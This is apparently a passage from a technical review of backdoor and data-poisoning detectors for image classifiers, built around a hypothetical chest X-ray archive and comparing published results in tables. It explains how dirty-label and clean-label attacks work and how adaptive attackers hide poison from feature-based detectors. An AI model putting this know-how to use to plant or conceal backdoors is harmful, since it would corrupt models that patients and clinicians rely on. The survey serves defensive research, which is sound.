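| 20% | 0.72 |
| 50% | 0.46 |
| 80% | 0.20 |
| 100% | 0.02 |

The average falls below one half once about 45% of the judges have learned the trigger, and a majority vote then misses most altered films. Vote entropy, which ignores the recorded label, peaks near the middle of the table, so it works poorly in both the best case and the worst.

### Detectors that look for contradiction

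The method in *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* is a true ensemble and the closest of these detectors to held-out voting. It divides the training set into groups so that training on one group does not improve predictions on another, which should separate poisoned samples from clean ones. Models trained on the groups then vote on which samples belong together.

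The paper compares this with spectral signatures, an older single-model detector. These are the results for one backdoor in CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. The numbers of poisoned images follow from the published counts.

| Poisoned images | Missed by spectral signatures | Clean images it removed | Missed by incompatibility clustering | Clean images it removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 219 | 7,470 | 2 | 3,494 |
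| 500 | 8 | 7,008 | 1 | 3,571 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 14,000 | 8 | 3,492 |

Incompatibility clustering had a detection rate of about 99% and a false-positive rate of about 7% in all three rows. Spectral signatures removed a preset number of images, so it discarded thousands of clean ones even when it removed almost no poisoned ones. However, with 1,000 poisoned images and a different backdoor, the attack still succeeded 84.5% of the time after incompatibility clustering, while spectral signatures removed every poisoned image along with 14,000 clean ones.

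At a false-positive rate of 7%, a detector would wrongly flag about 70,000 clean films in the X-ray archive. The smallest attack here poisoned 0.5% of the images, 20 times the share of poisoned films in the archive.

Khaddaj and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, also train many models, each on a random subset of the data, but use them to estimate how strongly each sample supports the model's predictions on other samples rather than to take a vote. They then look for a group of samples that support one another unusually strongly. This method assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, and they argue that every detector needs some assumption of this kind.

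Another detector, *De-Pois* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), checks samples against only one clean model. It starts with a trusted set a fifth the size of the training data and trains a generative network to produce more samples like the trusted ones. It then trains a "mimic" model on the enlarged set. A sample counts as poisoned if its score from the mimic is more than 1.96 standard deviations below the average score for the enlarged set.

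If the scores follow a bell curve, that threshold flags about 2.5% of clean samples. This hardly matters in one of Chen and colleagues' tests of the threshold, where half of the 24,000 images were poisoned. In the X-ray archive, the same rate would produce 25,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of the flagged films would be poisoned even if the detector caught all 250. The trusted set would also need 200,000 films.

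The headline result is an average above 0.9 for both accuracy and the $F_1$ score, a common summary of detection performance:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{detection rate}}{\text{precision} + \text{detection rate}}$$

De-Pois often appears in discussions of general-purpose poison detectors, but its test results are not evidence that it finds backdoors. The four main attacks in the tests include flipped labels and corrupted house prices, and none of them plants a trigger.

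### Detectors that learn the backdoor on purpose

A defender can also train a model to learn the backdoor as thoroughly as possible, then treat the samples it fits most easily as suspect. This method relies on the model learning the backdoor, which is what makes a held-out vote fail.

Aseervatham, Kerzazi and Bennani (2025), in *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks*, do this with an ensemble of three small networks. They expect a network with only one or two convolutional layers to learn a simple trigger well and the real task badly. The method has seven main steps:

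1. Train each small network on the untrusted data. For each class, take the 20 images that the network assigns to their recorded label with the most confidence.
2. Find the pixel that most affects the predictions for those images, and use a statistical test to compare its influence there with its influence on the class's least confident images. If the two do not differ significantly, treat the class as clean.
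3. In each remaining class, look for pixels that strongly affect the prediction but hardly vary among the 20 images. These pixels form a candidate trigger.
4. Paste the candidate onto images from other classes, and keep it if the network then assigns enough of them to the suspect class.
5. Train another small network to recognise the trigger.
6. Use that network to flag individual images.
7. Train a clean model, now that the poisoned images are known.

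The three networks vote only on whether a class is poisoned. Aseervatham and colleagues suggest a majority rule as one option, but in their experiments they treat a class as poisoned if even one network yields a trigger. They then keep the best combination of network and trigger for that class, so they flag individual images without a vote.

They poisoned 10% of the training data in CIFAR-10 and in Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images in 200 classes. The triggers were either opaque, as in the standard BadNets attack, or partly transparent, as in the Blended attack. In some tests the attacker targeted one class, and in others every class. They ran 80 configurations five times each and compared their method with three others. SCAn looks for clusters in one network's internal features, ABL picks out samples with very low loss, and AGPD, like SCAn, needs a few clean images from each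 class. The table gives average $F_1$ scores in per cent:

| Classes poisoned | Trigger | Dataset | Variance-based | SCAn | AGPD | ABL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Opaque | CIFAR-10 | 99.3 | 99.6 | 91.6 | 81.0 |
| One | Opaque | Tiny ImageNet | 99.0 | 97.4 | 73.9 | 92.3 |
| One | Transparent | CIFAR-10 | 96.3 | 96.1 | 90.4 | 76.5 |
| One | Transparent | Tiny ImageNet | 91.6 | 84.2 | 72.4 | 85.7 |
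| All | Opaque | CIFAR-10 | 93.6 | 0 | 84.9 | 55.8 |
| All | Opaque | Tiny ImageNet | 66.5 | 0 | 33.9 | 43.5 |
| All | Transparent | CIFAR-10 | 73.3 | 0.5 | 76.8 | 37.1 |
| All | Transparent | Tiny ImageNet | 17.2 | 0 | 28.3 | 16.3 |

When the attacker targeted one class, as in the X-ray example, the variance-based method did very well and needed no clean data. It did worst on faint triggers spread over many classes. On Tiny ImageNet, with every class poisoned and a 90% transparent trigger, it scored zero.

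The paper does not report false-positive rates, but the $F_1$ score limits how high they could be. At 10% poisoning, a score of 99.3% means a false-positive rate of at most about 0.16%. That is far lower than the other rates in this section so far, but it could still produce up to about 1,600 false alarms in the X-ray archive. A bigger uncertainty is whether the small networks would learn the trigger in the archive at all, because the poisoned share in these tests was 400 times as large. The method also looks for a trigger in a fixed place, so it might miss a square that moved from film to film.

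HARVEY, the method in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, trains a single reference model to depend more and more on the backdoor. After some ordinary training on the full dataset, it takes the half of the samples with the lowest loss as the first suspects. It then trains the reference model on the suspects, makes it unlearn the rest, recomputes the loss for every sample, and chooses a purer set of suspects, repeating this process 20 times. By the end, the reference model also gives a low loss to many clean samples from the attacker's target class, so HARVEY uses the reference model from the first round to remove some of them from the suspects. It then trains the final model on every sample that is not a suspect.

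In the results below, the attacks change labels and poison 10% of the data. The "Trojan" attack uses a small patch that the attacker optimises, the input-aware attack generates a different trigger for each image, and WaNet slightly warps the image. The false-positive rates are calculated from the published detection rates and precision.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: detection rate | CIFAR-10: precision | CIFAR-10: false-positive rate | Tiny ImageNet: detection rate | Tiny ImageNet: precision | Tiny ImageNet: false-positive rate |
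|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 56% | 8.8% | 100% | 99.5% | 0.05% |
| Trojan | 99.8% | 75% | 3.8% | 100% | 97% | 0.3% |
| Blended | 100% | 70% | 4.8% | 99.9% | 89% | 1.3% |
| Input-aware | 100% | 68% | 5.3% | 99.8% | 96% | 0.5% |
| WaNet | 98.5% | 67% | 5.3% | 99.5% | 96% | 0.5% |

After HARVEY removed the suspect examples, the attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time, and accuracy on clean images was almost the same as without a defence. The whole procedure took about 1.8 times as long as ordinary training. When the training data contained no poison, the procedure lowered accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.3 percentage points.

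Two of the methods in the comparison, DBD and D-ST, try to identify clean samples and treat the rest as suspect. On CIFAR-10, with the larger of two networks, DBD isolated 60% of the poison on average and D-ST isolated 85%. With the smaller network, DBD isolated 66% and D-ST 39%, while HARVEY isolated 99.7% with either network. The paper's explanation is that learning a backdoor is easier than learning the real task. If that is right, it is a problem for held-out voting, whose members must learn the real task well from a fraction of the data. But DBD and D-ST are not held-out ensembles, so this evidence is only indirect.

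HARVEY's first step would do little to concentrate the altered films in the X-ray archive. Even if all 250 were in the half with the lowest loss, they would make up 0.05% of the suspects, compared with 0.025% of the archive. Later rounds might concentrate them further, or the reference model might learn some common feature of easy films and never acquire the backdoor. The experiments do not include poisoned shares anywhere near that low.

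*PSBD* (2024) also relies on a model that has learned the backdoor. With dropout switched on, the model's predictions for clean samples tend to shift, while those for samples with the trigger stay unusually stable, so PSBD flags the most stable samples. It compares several predictions, as an ensemble does, but it is not a true ensemble because they all come from one set of parameters.

Confusion training uses a small trusted set to make a model unlearn the real task while it keeps training on the untrusted data. Ideally, the model retains only the backdoor, so the samples whose given labels it still predicts are the poisoned ones.

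### Detectors that look at one model's internal features

In a network trained on poisoned data, images with the trigger often have features (internal representations) unlike those of other images with the same label. Activation clustering sorts each class's features into two groups and treats a suspicious group as poison. Spectral signatures gives image $i$ in a class the score

$$\tau_i = \big((\phi(x_i) - \mu)\cdot v\big)^2$$

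where $\phi(x_i)$ is the image's features, $\mu$ is their average over the class, and $v$ is the direction in which they vary most. It removes the images with the highest scores. Neither method needs an ensemble or a held-out prediction.

Both depend on how the defender trained the network. In *Secure Transfer Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied users who download a pretrained image network and train only its last few layers because they lack the computing power to train the rest. They used CIFAR-10 with a network pretrained on another image set, and poisoned images made up 20% of the target class. Their comparison included confusion training and a related method, ASSET, both of which received 1,000 clean images.

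| Detector | BadNets: detection rate | BadNets: false-positive rate | BadNets: attack success after removal | Blended: detection rate | Blended: false-positive rate | Blended: attack success after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 92.2% | – | – | 89.1% |
| Activation clustering | 71.9% | 5.6% | 76.0% | 0% | 6.9% | 82.5% |
| Spectral signatures | 49.8% | 37.2% | 59.2% | 64.5% | 36.8% | 39.2% |
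| Confusion training | 0% | Not reported | 92.2% | 0% | Not reported | 89.1% |
| ASSET | 32.2% | 1.2% | 64.7% | 22.9% | 1.5% | 87.1% |

None of the detectors came close to removing the backdoor. Spectral signatures found half of the BadNets images, but flagging the same number of images at random would have found 37%. Activation clustering caught 72%, but the model trained on the remaining data still learned the trigger from the other 28%, and the attack succeeded three times out of four.

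Zhang and colleagues say this happens because most of the network no longer changes during training. When they trained the whole network on the poisoned data, its features clearly separated poisoned images from clean ones. When they trained only the last layers, which apply simple transformations to the fixed network's output, the two groups blended together.

The assumption that models learn poisoned images more easily than clean ones also failed in this setting. The network learned BadNets images about as fast as clean ones, and Blended images more slowly. On a set of traffic signs, ABL selected the 1% of training images with the lowest loss, 392 in all, and none was poisoned in either attack. Even among the lowest 10%, it found only 36 poisoned images for BadNets and none for Blended. HARVEY makes the same assumption about loss, so it might fail here too.

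This affects the X-ray ensemble because a defender with 20,000 films per member would probably start from a pretrained network. Zhang and colleagues did not test held-out voting, and these results don't show that it would fail, because it doesn't require the poison to stand out in the features or have a low loss. They propose finding a small set of very typical samples and expanding it gradually, since they consider it easier to find some clean samples than every poisoned one.

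### Attackers who know the detector

Detectors based on internal features were an obvious target for adaptive attackers. These detectors assume that the features of poisoned samples form a separate group, and Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, designed attacks in which they do not. Zhang and colleagues regard such attacks as having invalidated the assumption. The detectors' poor results in Zhang and colleagues' own tests are in one respect more worrying, because those tests used ordinary BadNets and Blended attacks, which were not designed to evade these detectors.

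An attack that hides poison from one detector may leave it visible to another. In *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) report that Adap-Blend is hard to see in a network's features but visible in the image, and that the reverse is true of WaNet. They also mention Grond, which is hard to see in the image, the features and the network's parameters. In principle, a defender could combine a feature-based detector with a held-out vote, because a false label can still conflict with a clean member's prediction when the features look normal. The detectors' published tests do not include this combination.

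*Two Sides of the Same Coin* tests HARVEY against an attacker who tries to make it isolate clean images instead of poisoned ones. The attack reduced the quality of the split. For WaNet, the $F_1$ score fell from 80% to 53%, and accuracy on clean images dropped by about three percentage points. But most of the mistakes were clean images that HARVEY discarded, and the backdoor never succeeded more than 2.6% of the time. This is a good result, but it covers only one strategy, chosen by the method's own designers, and an outside attacker might find a more effective one.

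There is less evidence about the variance-based ensemble. Aseervatham and colleagues varied the trigger's appearance, position and transparency, but they did not test poison designed to defeat their three networks.

### Whether several models do better than one

Only some of these detectors use several models, and they use them in different ways:

| Detector | Models | Do the models vote on individual samples? |
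|---|---|---|
| Incompatibility clustering | Several, trained on different groups of samples | Yes |
| The method in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* | Many, trained on random subsets | No, they provide estimates of how samples support one another |
| Variance-based defence | Three small networks | No, they vote on classes |
| PSBD | One, run with and without dropout | No, but it compares repeated predictions |
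| De-Pois | One mimic model as the judge | No |
| HARVEY | One reference model, trained in rounds | No |
| Confusion training, activation clustering, spectral signatures | One | No |

None of the studies here reports a test of whether the ensemble itself helps. Such a test would compare the same detector with one member and with several, on the same attack, with the same number of samples flagged. Total computing time should also be equal, since one large model may be a better use of it than many small ones. Aseervatham and colleagues argue, plausibly, that relying on a single small network might not be robust, but they give no results for one network alone. Their comparisons with SCAn, AGPD and ABL change the whole method, including the type of network.

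These comparisons don't include the simple held-out vote either. The case for using it against dirty-label backdoors therefore rests on the argument about contradiction and on results from related problems, such as mislabelled images and attacks in network traffic.

The nearest thing to an independent comparison comes from Abad and colleagues, who re-tested incompatibility clustering and spectral signatures on CIFAR-100. This set has as many images as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. The table averages over several types of network and up to five attacks, one of which leaves labels correct:

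| Poisoned share | Attack success after incompatibility clustering | Attack success after spectral signatures | Accuracy after incompatibility clustering | Accuracy after spectral signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 69.2% | 69.1% |
| 0.5% | 55.9% | 41.4% | 69.2% | 53.6% |
| 1% | 65.7% | 63.5% | 68.5% | 57.9% |
| 5% | 80.0% | 79.6% | 66.7% | 55.0% |
| 20% | 95.1% | 95.3% | 63.9% | 46.5% |

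The ensemble method preserved accuracy better than the single-model method, but it was no better at stopping the attacks, and at 0.5% it was worse. BadNets, the simplest of the five attacks, still succeeded 93.8% of the time after incompatibility clustering. In the original experiments, by contrast, incompatibility clustering missed only one to eight poisoned images in the tests tabulated above.

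The default settings may explain part of the result. Abad and colleagues used them for every method and acknowledge that this probably made several defences look worse than they could be. Default performance is still relevant, because a defender who doesn't know the attack can't tune the settings to it. Another possible explanation is that CIFAR-100 has only 500 images per class, which makes it harder for models trained on small groups to learn the real task. The re-test did not separate these explanations.

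### What is wrong with the published tests

The review by Abad and colleagues covers papers published at nine leading conferences between 2018 and 2025. Over 73% of the defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and only about 20% on ImageNet. The most common attacks were BadNets and Blended, both from 2017, and the newest of the five most common dates from 2021. Most attacks changed the labels and used visible triggers, and only nine papers measured how well the attack was hidden.

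About 58% of the papers in the review considered an adaptive attacker (67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences), although the review's introduction claims that researchers almost never test defences against one. The count does not establish how strong those attackers were.

Less than 5% of the defences were applied before training, while nearly 60% worked on a finished model. Only about 5% of papers reported running time. This is a serious omission for ensembles because the number of training runs can determine whether the method is practical. In the review's own experiments, incompatibility clustering sometimes failed to finish within ten hours.

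Those experiments covered 15 defences, four types of network and three datasets, and used more than 170 days of computing time. Performance on one dataset was a poor guide to performance on another. Metasift, which selects clean data before training, was the only defence that worked well on ImageNet. It reduced attack success to 1% or less and left accuracy between roughly 66% and 80%. On CIFAR-100, it left accuracy at about 12%, even when the data contained no poison, so running such a defence as a precaution could ruin a good model.

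The researchers ran each defence ten times against BadNets on CIFAR-100, with 0.5% of the images poisoned. Accuracy was stable across runs for most defences, but attack success varied widely for more than half of them. A single successful run is therefore weak evidence that a defence will work again.

These results are also hard to apply to a large archive because the experiments usually poison a larger share of the data than an attacker might. The most common shares in the literature are 1% and 5%. The review treats 0.5% as a subtle attack, and only about 5% of the papers tested one. In a million X-rays, 0.5% would be 5,000 altered films, 20 times the number in the example.

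## How the detectors have done against attacks that leave labels correct

A clean-label attack gives a held-out vote no false label to contradict, and more accurate members only agree with the recorded label more often.

### Why the vote finds nothing

Suppose the defender splits the X-ray archive by hospital, and 49 ensemble members vote on four films from a hospital they did not train on. All four films are labeled "normal". The vote counts are invented.

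| Film | What a radiologist sees | Votes for normal | Votes for pneumonia | Share rejecting the label | Flagged by majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary film | Healthy chest | 47 | 2 | 0.04 | No |
| Dirty-label backdoor | Pneumonia, white square | 5 | 44 | 0.90 | Yes |
| Clean-label backdoor | Healthy chest, white square | 46 | 3 | 0.06 | No |
| Clean-label targeted attack | Healthy chest | 46 | 3 | 0.06 | No |

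The clean-label films score almost the same as the ordinary one. A threshold low enough to catch them would also flag every clean film that three of the 49 members misread. Adding members would not help. (The members can still outvote one that has learned the poison, which protects predictions without finding the films.)

The table assumes that the ensemble members classify images correctly despite the attacker's faint noise. If they all start from the same pretrained network that the attacker used to compute the noise, they may misclassify the healthy chest as pneumonia, contradicting its label, and the vote would then flag the image. None of the studies below tests a held-out ensemble in this situation.

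Poisoned films with correct labels must still change the model somehow, so a defender can look for signs other than a wrong label. A poisoned film may have odd neighbours in feature space, the network's internal representation, or an unusually strong influence on one particular prediction. That prediction may also change when the defender leaves a group of films out of training.

### Starting from two known poisons

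*SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, October 2026) compared detectors on clean-label poison from three targeted attacks. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the first, feature collision, which moves poisoned images close to one target image in feature space. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020) surrounds the target with poisoned images instead. Witches' Brew, by Geiping and colleagues, makes the poisoned images push the model's parameters in roughly the direction that a mislabelled copy of the target would. Later papers call this attack gradient matching, and it works even on networks trained from scratch.

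The tests followed *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, the benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues, which standardises attack settings and scoring. Feature collision is a weak attack under the benchmark's limits on pixel changes. Without a defence, it succeeded in only 15% to 35% of Han and colleagues' trials, compared with 95% to 100% for bullseye polytope, so stopping feature collision is a smaller achievement.

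Their own detector, SAGE, assumes that an expert has already examined a few training images and established which are poisoned. On CIFAR-10, it starts with two confirmed clean images from each of the ten classes and two confirmed poisoned ones. A network trained on a separate set of photographs turns each image into a list of numbers $z$. The score of image $i$ is

$$\hat g_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau \cos(z_i, z_j)}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau \cos(z_i, z_j)}}$$

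The sums run over the 22 confirmed images. The label $g_j$ is 1 for a poisoned image and 0 for a clean one, the cosine measures similarity, and $\tau$ controls how much more the closest images count. SAGE removes an image if its score is at least 0.5. With $\tau = 13$, one of the values in the paper, an image with similarity 0.9 to both poisons and 0.5 to every clean image scores 0.95. If its similarity to the clean images were 0.75, it would score 0.41 and stay in the data.

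These are average results for 500 poisoned images, with each pixel changed by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels. Each attack success rate comes from 20 trials, so a rate of 5% means one success.

| Detector | Feature collision: poisons found | Images removed | Attack success | Bullseye polytope: poisons found | Images removed | Attack success | Gradient matching: poisons found | Images removed | Attack success |
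|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 25% | – | – | 100% | – | – | 95% |
| SAGE | 497 | 769 | 0% | 496 | 832 | 0% | 480 | 897 | 5% |
| Deep k-NN | 85 | 273 | 10% | 176 | 363 | 0% | 39 | 225 | 10% |
| EPIc | 454 | 9,190 | 0% | 481 | 9,237 | 15% | 60 | 20,174 | 5% |
| Meta-Sift | 42 | 1,000 | 25% | 84 | 1,000 | 35% | 51 | 1,000 | 40% |

With limits of 8, 16 and 22 brightness levels, SAGE's detection rate was at least 96%, and its false-positive rate was between about 0.55% and 1%. These are very good results for poison that people can hardly see. In the X-ray archive, the same false-positive rates would still produce 5,500 to 10,000 false alarms.

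The attack success rates for gradient matching are harder to trust. Deep k-NN removed only 225 of the 50,000 images, yet the model's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 90.1%. EPIc removed 40% of the images, and accuracy was only about two points lower than with Deep k-NN. Removing 225 images should barely affect accuracy, so something else probably differed between the defended and undefended training runs. That difference may also have weakened the attack, though it would not affect the counts of poisons found.

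SAGE also needs two confirmed poisoned samples to start. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of images poisoned by such small changes. If radiologists did no better, they would have to read about 57,000 randomly chosen films from the archive to expect to find two of the 250 poisoned ones. SAGE therefore seems better suited to an investigation that has already traced a few poisoned samples by other means.

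SAGE's results also depend on how the confirmed clean images are chosen. When Han and colleagues chose them at random, without balancing the classes, SAGE removed 1,500 to 2,200 clean images instead of about 200. They did not test SAGE with a poisoned image among the supposedly clean ones. They do report that another detector, which relies on 100 trusted images, did worse than guessing when just one of those images was poisoned.

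De-Pois needs far more trusted samples. Chen and colleagues include a targeted clean-label attack among the four they consider, but Han and colleagues report that De-Pois's accuracy and $F_1$ score fall from about 0.9 to 0.7 as the trusted set shrinks from 20% of the training data to 0.5%.

SAGE did less well on Tiny ImageNet. It found 126 of 250 poisons, and the attack succeeded in two of 20 trials instead of six. Han and colleagues warn that performance may also drop on medical images, because the network that measures similarity was trained on ordinary photographs.

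### Comparing a sample's label with its neighbours'

Deep k-NN needs no confirmed poisons. Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, find each training image's $k$ nearest neighbours in feature space and remove the image if its label is not the most common one among them. Like an ensemble filter, the method compares labels with predictions, but it uses a single nearest-neighbour classifier. It works because the attacker's changes make the classifier predict the wrong class, which conflicts with the image's correct label. For example, a picture of a frog altered so that its features resemble those of an aeroplane has mostly aeroplanes as neighbours, so it is removed.

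If an attacker places $n$ poisons together, $k$ should be larger than $2n$ so that the poisons cannot form a majority among their own neighbours. The defender does not know $n$, but Peri and colleagues found that setting $k$ to one to two times the number of samples per class worked well.

Their method found 799 of 800 poisons across 16 feature-collision attacks and removed 0.6% of the clean images, or about six clean images for every poisoned one. Against convex polytope, an earlier attack related to bullseye polytope, it found all 510 poisons and removed 4.3% of the clean images. The simpler method of removing the images farthest from the centre of their class found 509 of those 510 poisons, but only 395 of the 800 feature-collision poisons.

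*Strong Baseline Defenses Against Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks* (Gupta, Huang and colleagues, 2019) is the same paper under an earlier title, so it is not independent support for these results.

Later tests were much less favourable. In Han and colleagues' comparison, Deep k-NN found only 19 to 219 of 500 poisons, depending on the attack and the limit on pixel changes. The size of the pixel changes probably explains part of the gap. Peri and colleagues' feature-collision attack began by overlaying a faint copy of the target on each poisoned image, and it discouraged large changes but set no fixed limit on them. Han and colleagues' results show that larger changes are easier to detect. Against feature collision, Deep k-NN found 34 poisons when pixels could change by 8 levels, 85 at 16 levels and 115 at 22.

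*Dirty and Clean-Label attack detection using GAN discriminators* (2025) shows the same pattern in images of handwritten digits. It uses a separate discriminator, a network trained to tell real images from artificial ones, for each digit. The discriminators stopped missing poisons once the limit on changes reached about 0.2 or 0.3. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.2 allows changes of up to 51 brightness levels. The discriminators also flagged a steady number of clean images. The paper treats this as a minor problem because each false alarm only gives a person one more image to review, but the extra reviewing is hard to accept for an archive of a million films.

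Another difference is that Peri and colleagues measured distances with a network trained only on clean data. A hospital that trains its first network on the poisoned archive has no such network. A public pretrained network might work instead, if its features separate healthy from diseased lungs well enough.

The rule for choosing $k$ also comes from a task with ten classes. With only two equally common classes, a $k$ of twice the class size would include the whole archive, so every film would get the same tied vote. Even with a smaller $k$, a target class that is a rare diagnosis may supply too few neighbours to outvote the poison. Peri and colleagues found that detection became less reliable when the target class had less than 70% as many images as the others. In their tests, copying its images until the classes were the same size fixed this.

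Using different network architectures doesn't guarantee protection either. In the convex polytope tests, the attacker used an ensemble of six architectures to make poison that would also work on two others.

### Looking for the poisons that do the damage

A defender may not need to find every poison. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) looked for the smallest subset of 500 poisons that was responsible for an attack's success. That subset was about 8% of the poisons for gradient matching on a network trained from scratch, and around 90% for bullseye polytope on a pretrained network where only the last layer was retrained.

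The harmful poisons were not the samples with the highest loss or the lowest confidence, so removing those samples mostly removed clean images. This is bad news for many of the scores that find wrong labels. But the harmful poisons did stand out by their gradients. A sample's gradient is the direction in which it pushes the model's parameters. Each harmful poison came to push in a direction unlike the other samples in its class, and unlike the other harmful poisons. EPIc, the defence that removed most of the smallest groups in the Waterbirds tests, uses this difference:

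1. Train the model on all the data for several passes.
2. In each class, choose a set of representative samples, called medoids, whose gradients are together as close as possible to those of the whole class.
3. Assign every sample to the medoid with the most similar gradient.
4. Remove any medoid that represents only itself.
5. Continue training, and repeat steps 2 to 4 every few passes.

EPIc uses one model, needs no trusted data, and took little longer than ordinary training. These are the published results on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images poisoned:

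| Attack | How the network was trained | Attack success without EPIc | With EPIc | Accuracy without EPIc | With EPIc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | From scratch | 45% | 1% | 95.0% | 90.3% |
| Bullseye polytope | Last layer only | 86% | 1% | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Bullseye polytope | All layers of a pretrained network | 80% | 0% | 92.2% | 92.4% |
| Feature collision | Last layer only | 40% | 0% | 94.7% | 94.8% |

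Without a defence, gradient matching succeeded 25% of the time after 40 passes through the data and 45% after 200. Deep k-NN reduced the 40-pass rate only to 21%. A detector tested only on short training runs may therefore look better than it is.

The results in *SAGE* look very different if one counts the poisons removed. Against gradient matching, EPIc removed about 40% of the training images but only 12% of the poisons. Removing the same number of images at random would have caught more. Yang and colleagues' explanation roughly predicts this, because they found that the harmless poisons form large clusters, which EPIc keeps. The attack would fail if the 60 poisons EPIc removed included the 40 or so that mattered, but Han and colleagues did not check whether they did.

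For a hospital, 40% of its films is a lot to lose. Poisons that are harmless to the current model would also stay in the archive, and they may harm the next one. Yang and colleagues prove a bound on how much EPIc changes the training loss, but the bound does not guarantee that EPIc will remove the poison.

### Backdoors with correct labels

Han and colleagues also tested four clean-label backdoors. In each, the attacker poisoned 10% of the target class, or 500 images. Narcissus uses a specially computed trigger, and the three "Wicked" attacks choose which images to poison so that an existing kind of trigger works better. The table gives attack success over ten runs:

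| Detector | Narcissus | Wicked-BadNets | Wicked-Blended | Wicked-SIG | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 90% | 94% | 94% | 95% |
| SAGE | 13% | 27% | 46% | 34% | 93–95% |
| Activation clustering | 4% | 89% | 94% | 94% | 90–95% |
| SPECTRE | 12% | 90% | 56% | 76% | 90–94% |
| Confusion training | 10% | 81% | 57% | 76% | 91–95% |
| FLARE | 5% | 7% | 10% | 7% | 46–55% |

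SAGE was the most consistent of the usable methods, but the backdoors still worked 27% to 46% of the time. FLARE nearly stopped the attacks but ruined the model. Activation clustering did better than SAGE against Narcissus but almost nothing against the other attacks, so a defender who had tested it only on Narcissus would have badly overestimated it. The paper reports how many poisoned examples were found for the targeted attacks but not for these backdoors, so the detection rates for the backdoors are unknown.

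Yang and colleagues tested EPIc on another backdoor, Sleeper Agent, which hides its trigger during training. Attack success fell from 79% to 12%, and accuracy fell from 94% to 88%.

Finding a backdoor in a finished model may be harder. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) tried to identify the class a backdoor targets, but neither its own method nor earlier ones could do this reliably for clean-label backdoors. One version of the method flagged unusually low scores as well as unusually high ones, because clean-label target classes tended to score low. This helped with Narcissus, but that version failed on dirty-label backdoors and rated clean models as more suspicious than backdoored ones. The paper concludes that the traces it could measure were no larger than normal variation among clean models.

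### Tracing one prediction back to the training data

If a clinic notices that the classifier has read a patient's obvious pneumonia as normal, it can work backwards from that film. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, estimate how much each training sample contributed to one prediction. They save copies of the model during training. For each copy $t$, they compute the gradient $g_i$ of training sample $i$ and the gradient $g_{\text{te}}$ of the suspicious film, using the model's final answer as that film's label. The influence score is

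$$\mathrm{GAS}_i = \sum_t \frac{\eta_t}{b}\,\frac{g_i^{(t)} \cdot g_{\text{te}}^{(t)}}{\|g_i^{(t)}\|\,\|g_{\text{te}}^{(t)}\|}$$

where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate and $b$ the number of samples in a batch. The score is high for a sample that kept pushing the model towards the suspicious answer.

Older estimates do not divide by the lengths of the gradients. A sample that the model already fits well has a short gradient, so those estimates treat it as unimportant. Poisoned samples often end training with a low loss, so they tend to be treated this way.

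Hammoudeh and Lowd demonstrated the problem with 10,000 photographs of frogs and aeroplanes plus 150 handwritten zeros labelled "aeroplane". This setup imitates a crude backdoor, not a clean-label attack. Networks classified the zeros almost at random when trained without them, and always as aeroplanes when trained with them. The zeros in the training data were clearly responsible, yet no older estimate consistently ranked zeros among the five most influential samples. Dividing the estimates by the gradient lengths increased the rankings' area under the precision-recall curve by a factor of up to 25.

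The full method does not require the defender to know the target in advance. It examines a list of cases the defender cares about, looks for any with an unusual number of highly influential training samples, and removes those samples. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that, in tests on images, speech and text, it often found every poisoned sample without flagging a clean one.

But the method can find poison only if its target is on the list. A hospital could check last month's films, but it could not find poison aimed at a patient who has not yet been X-rayed. To find a backdoor, it would need at least one film with the trigger. The method is therefore better for investigating a suspicious result than for routine checks before training.

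Hammoudeh and Lowd's detector uses one model, although influence varies a good deal from one training run to another. They mention averaging the influence scores over several models but did not test this. An ensemble would be well suited to it, and the method would not depend on any label being wrong.

A defender can also use an ensemble to measure each group's influence directly, by leaving that group out of training. Suppose the model trained on all 50 hospitals gives the suspicious film a 4% probability of pneumonia. The defender then trains 50 more models, each without one hospital. If 49 of them give probabilities between 2% and 10%, but the model trained without hospital C gives 91%, something in C's data caused the error, even if every label there is correct.

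This takes about 49 times as much compute as one ordinary training run. Like testing by source, it would miss poison spread evenly across the hospitals. The result also does not prove an attack, because C may be the only hospital with healthy patients whose films look like this one.

Hammoudeh and Lowd ran a related check on unpoisoned photographs. They removed the samples with the most influence on one test image and retrained 20 models. Those models misclassified the image more often than models trained after removing random samples. This supports using removal to confirm influence, but Hammoudeh and Lowd removed individually selected samples, not whole sources.

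### What happens when the attacker knows the detector

Almost none of the good results come from tests against an adaptive attacker:

| Detector | Does it use an ensemble? | Must the defender know the target? | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | No | No | Discussed but not tested |
| Deep k-NN | No | No | Not tested |
| EPIc | No | No | Discussed but not tested |
| Hammoudeh and Lowd's method | No, it uses saved copies of one model | No, but the target must be among the cases examined | Tested, and the method remained effective |

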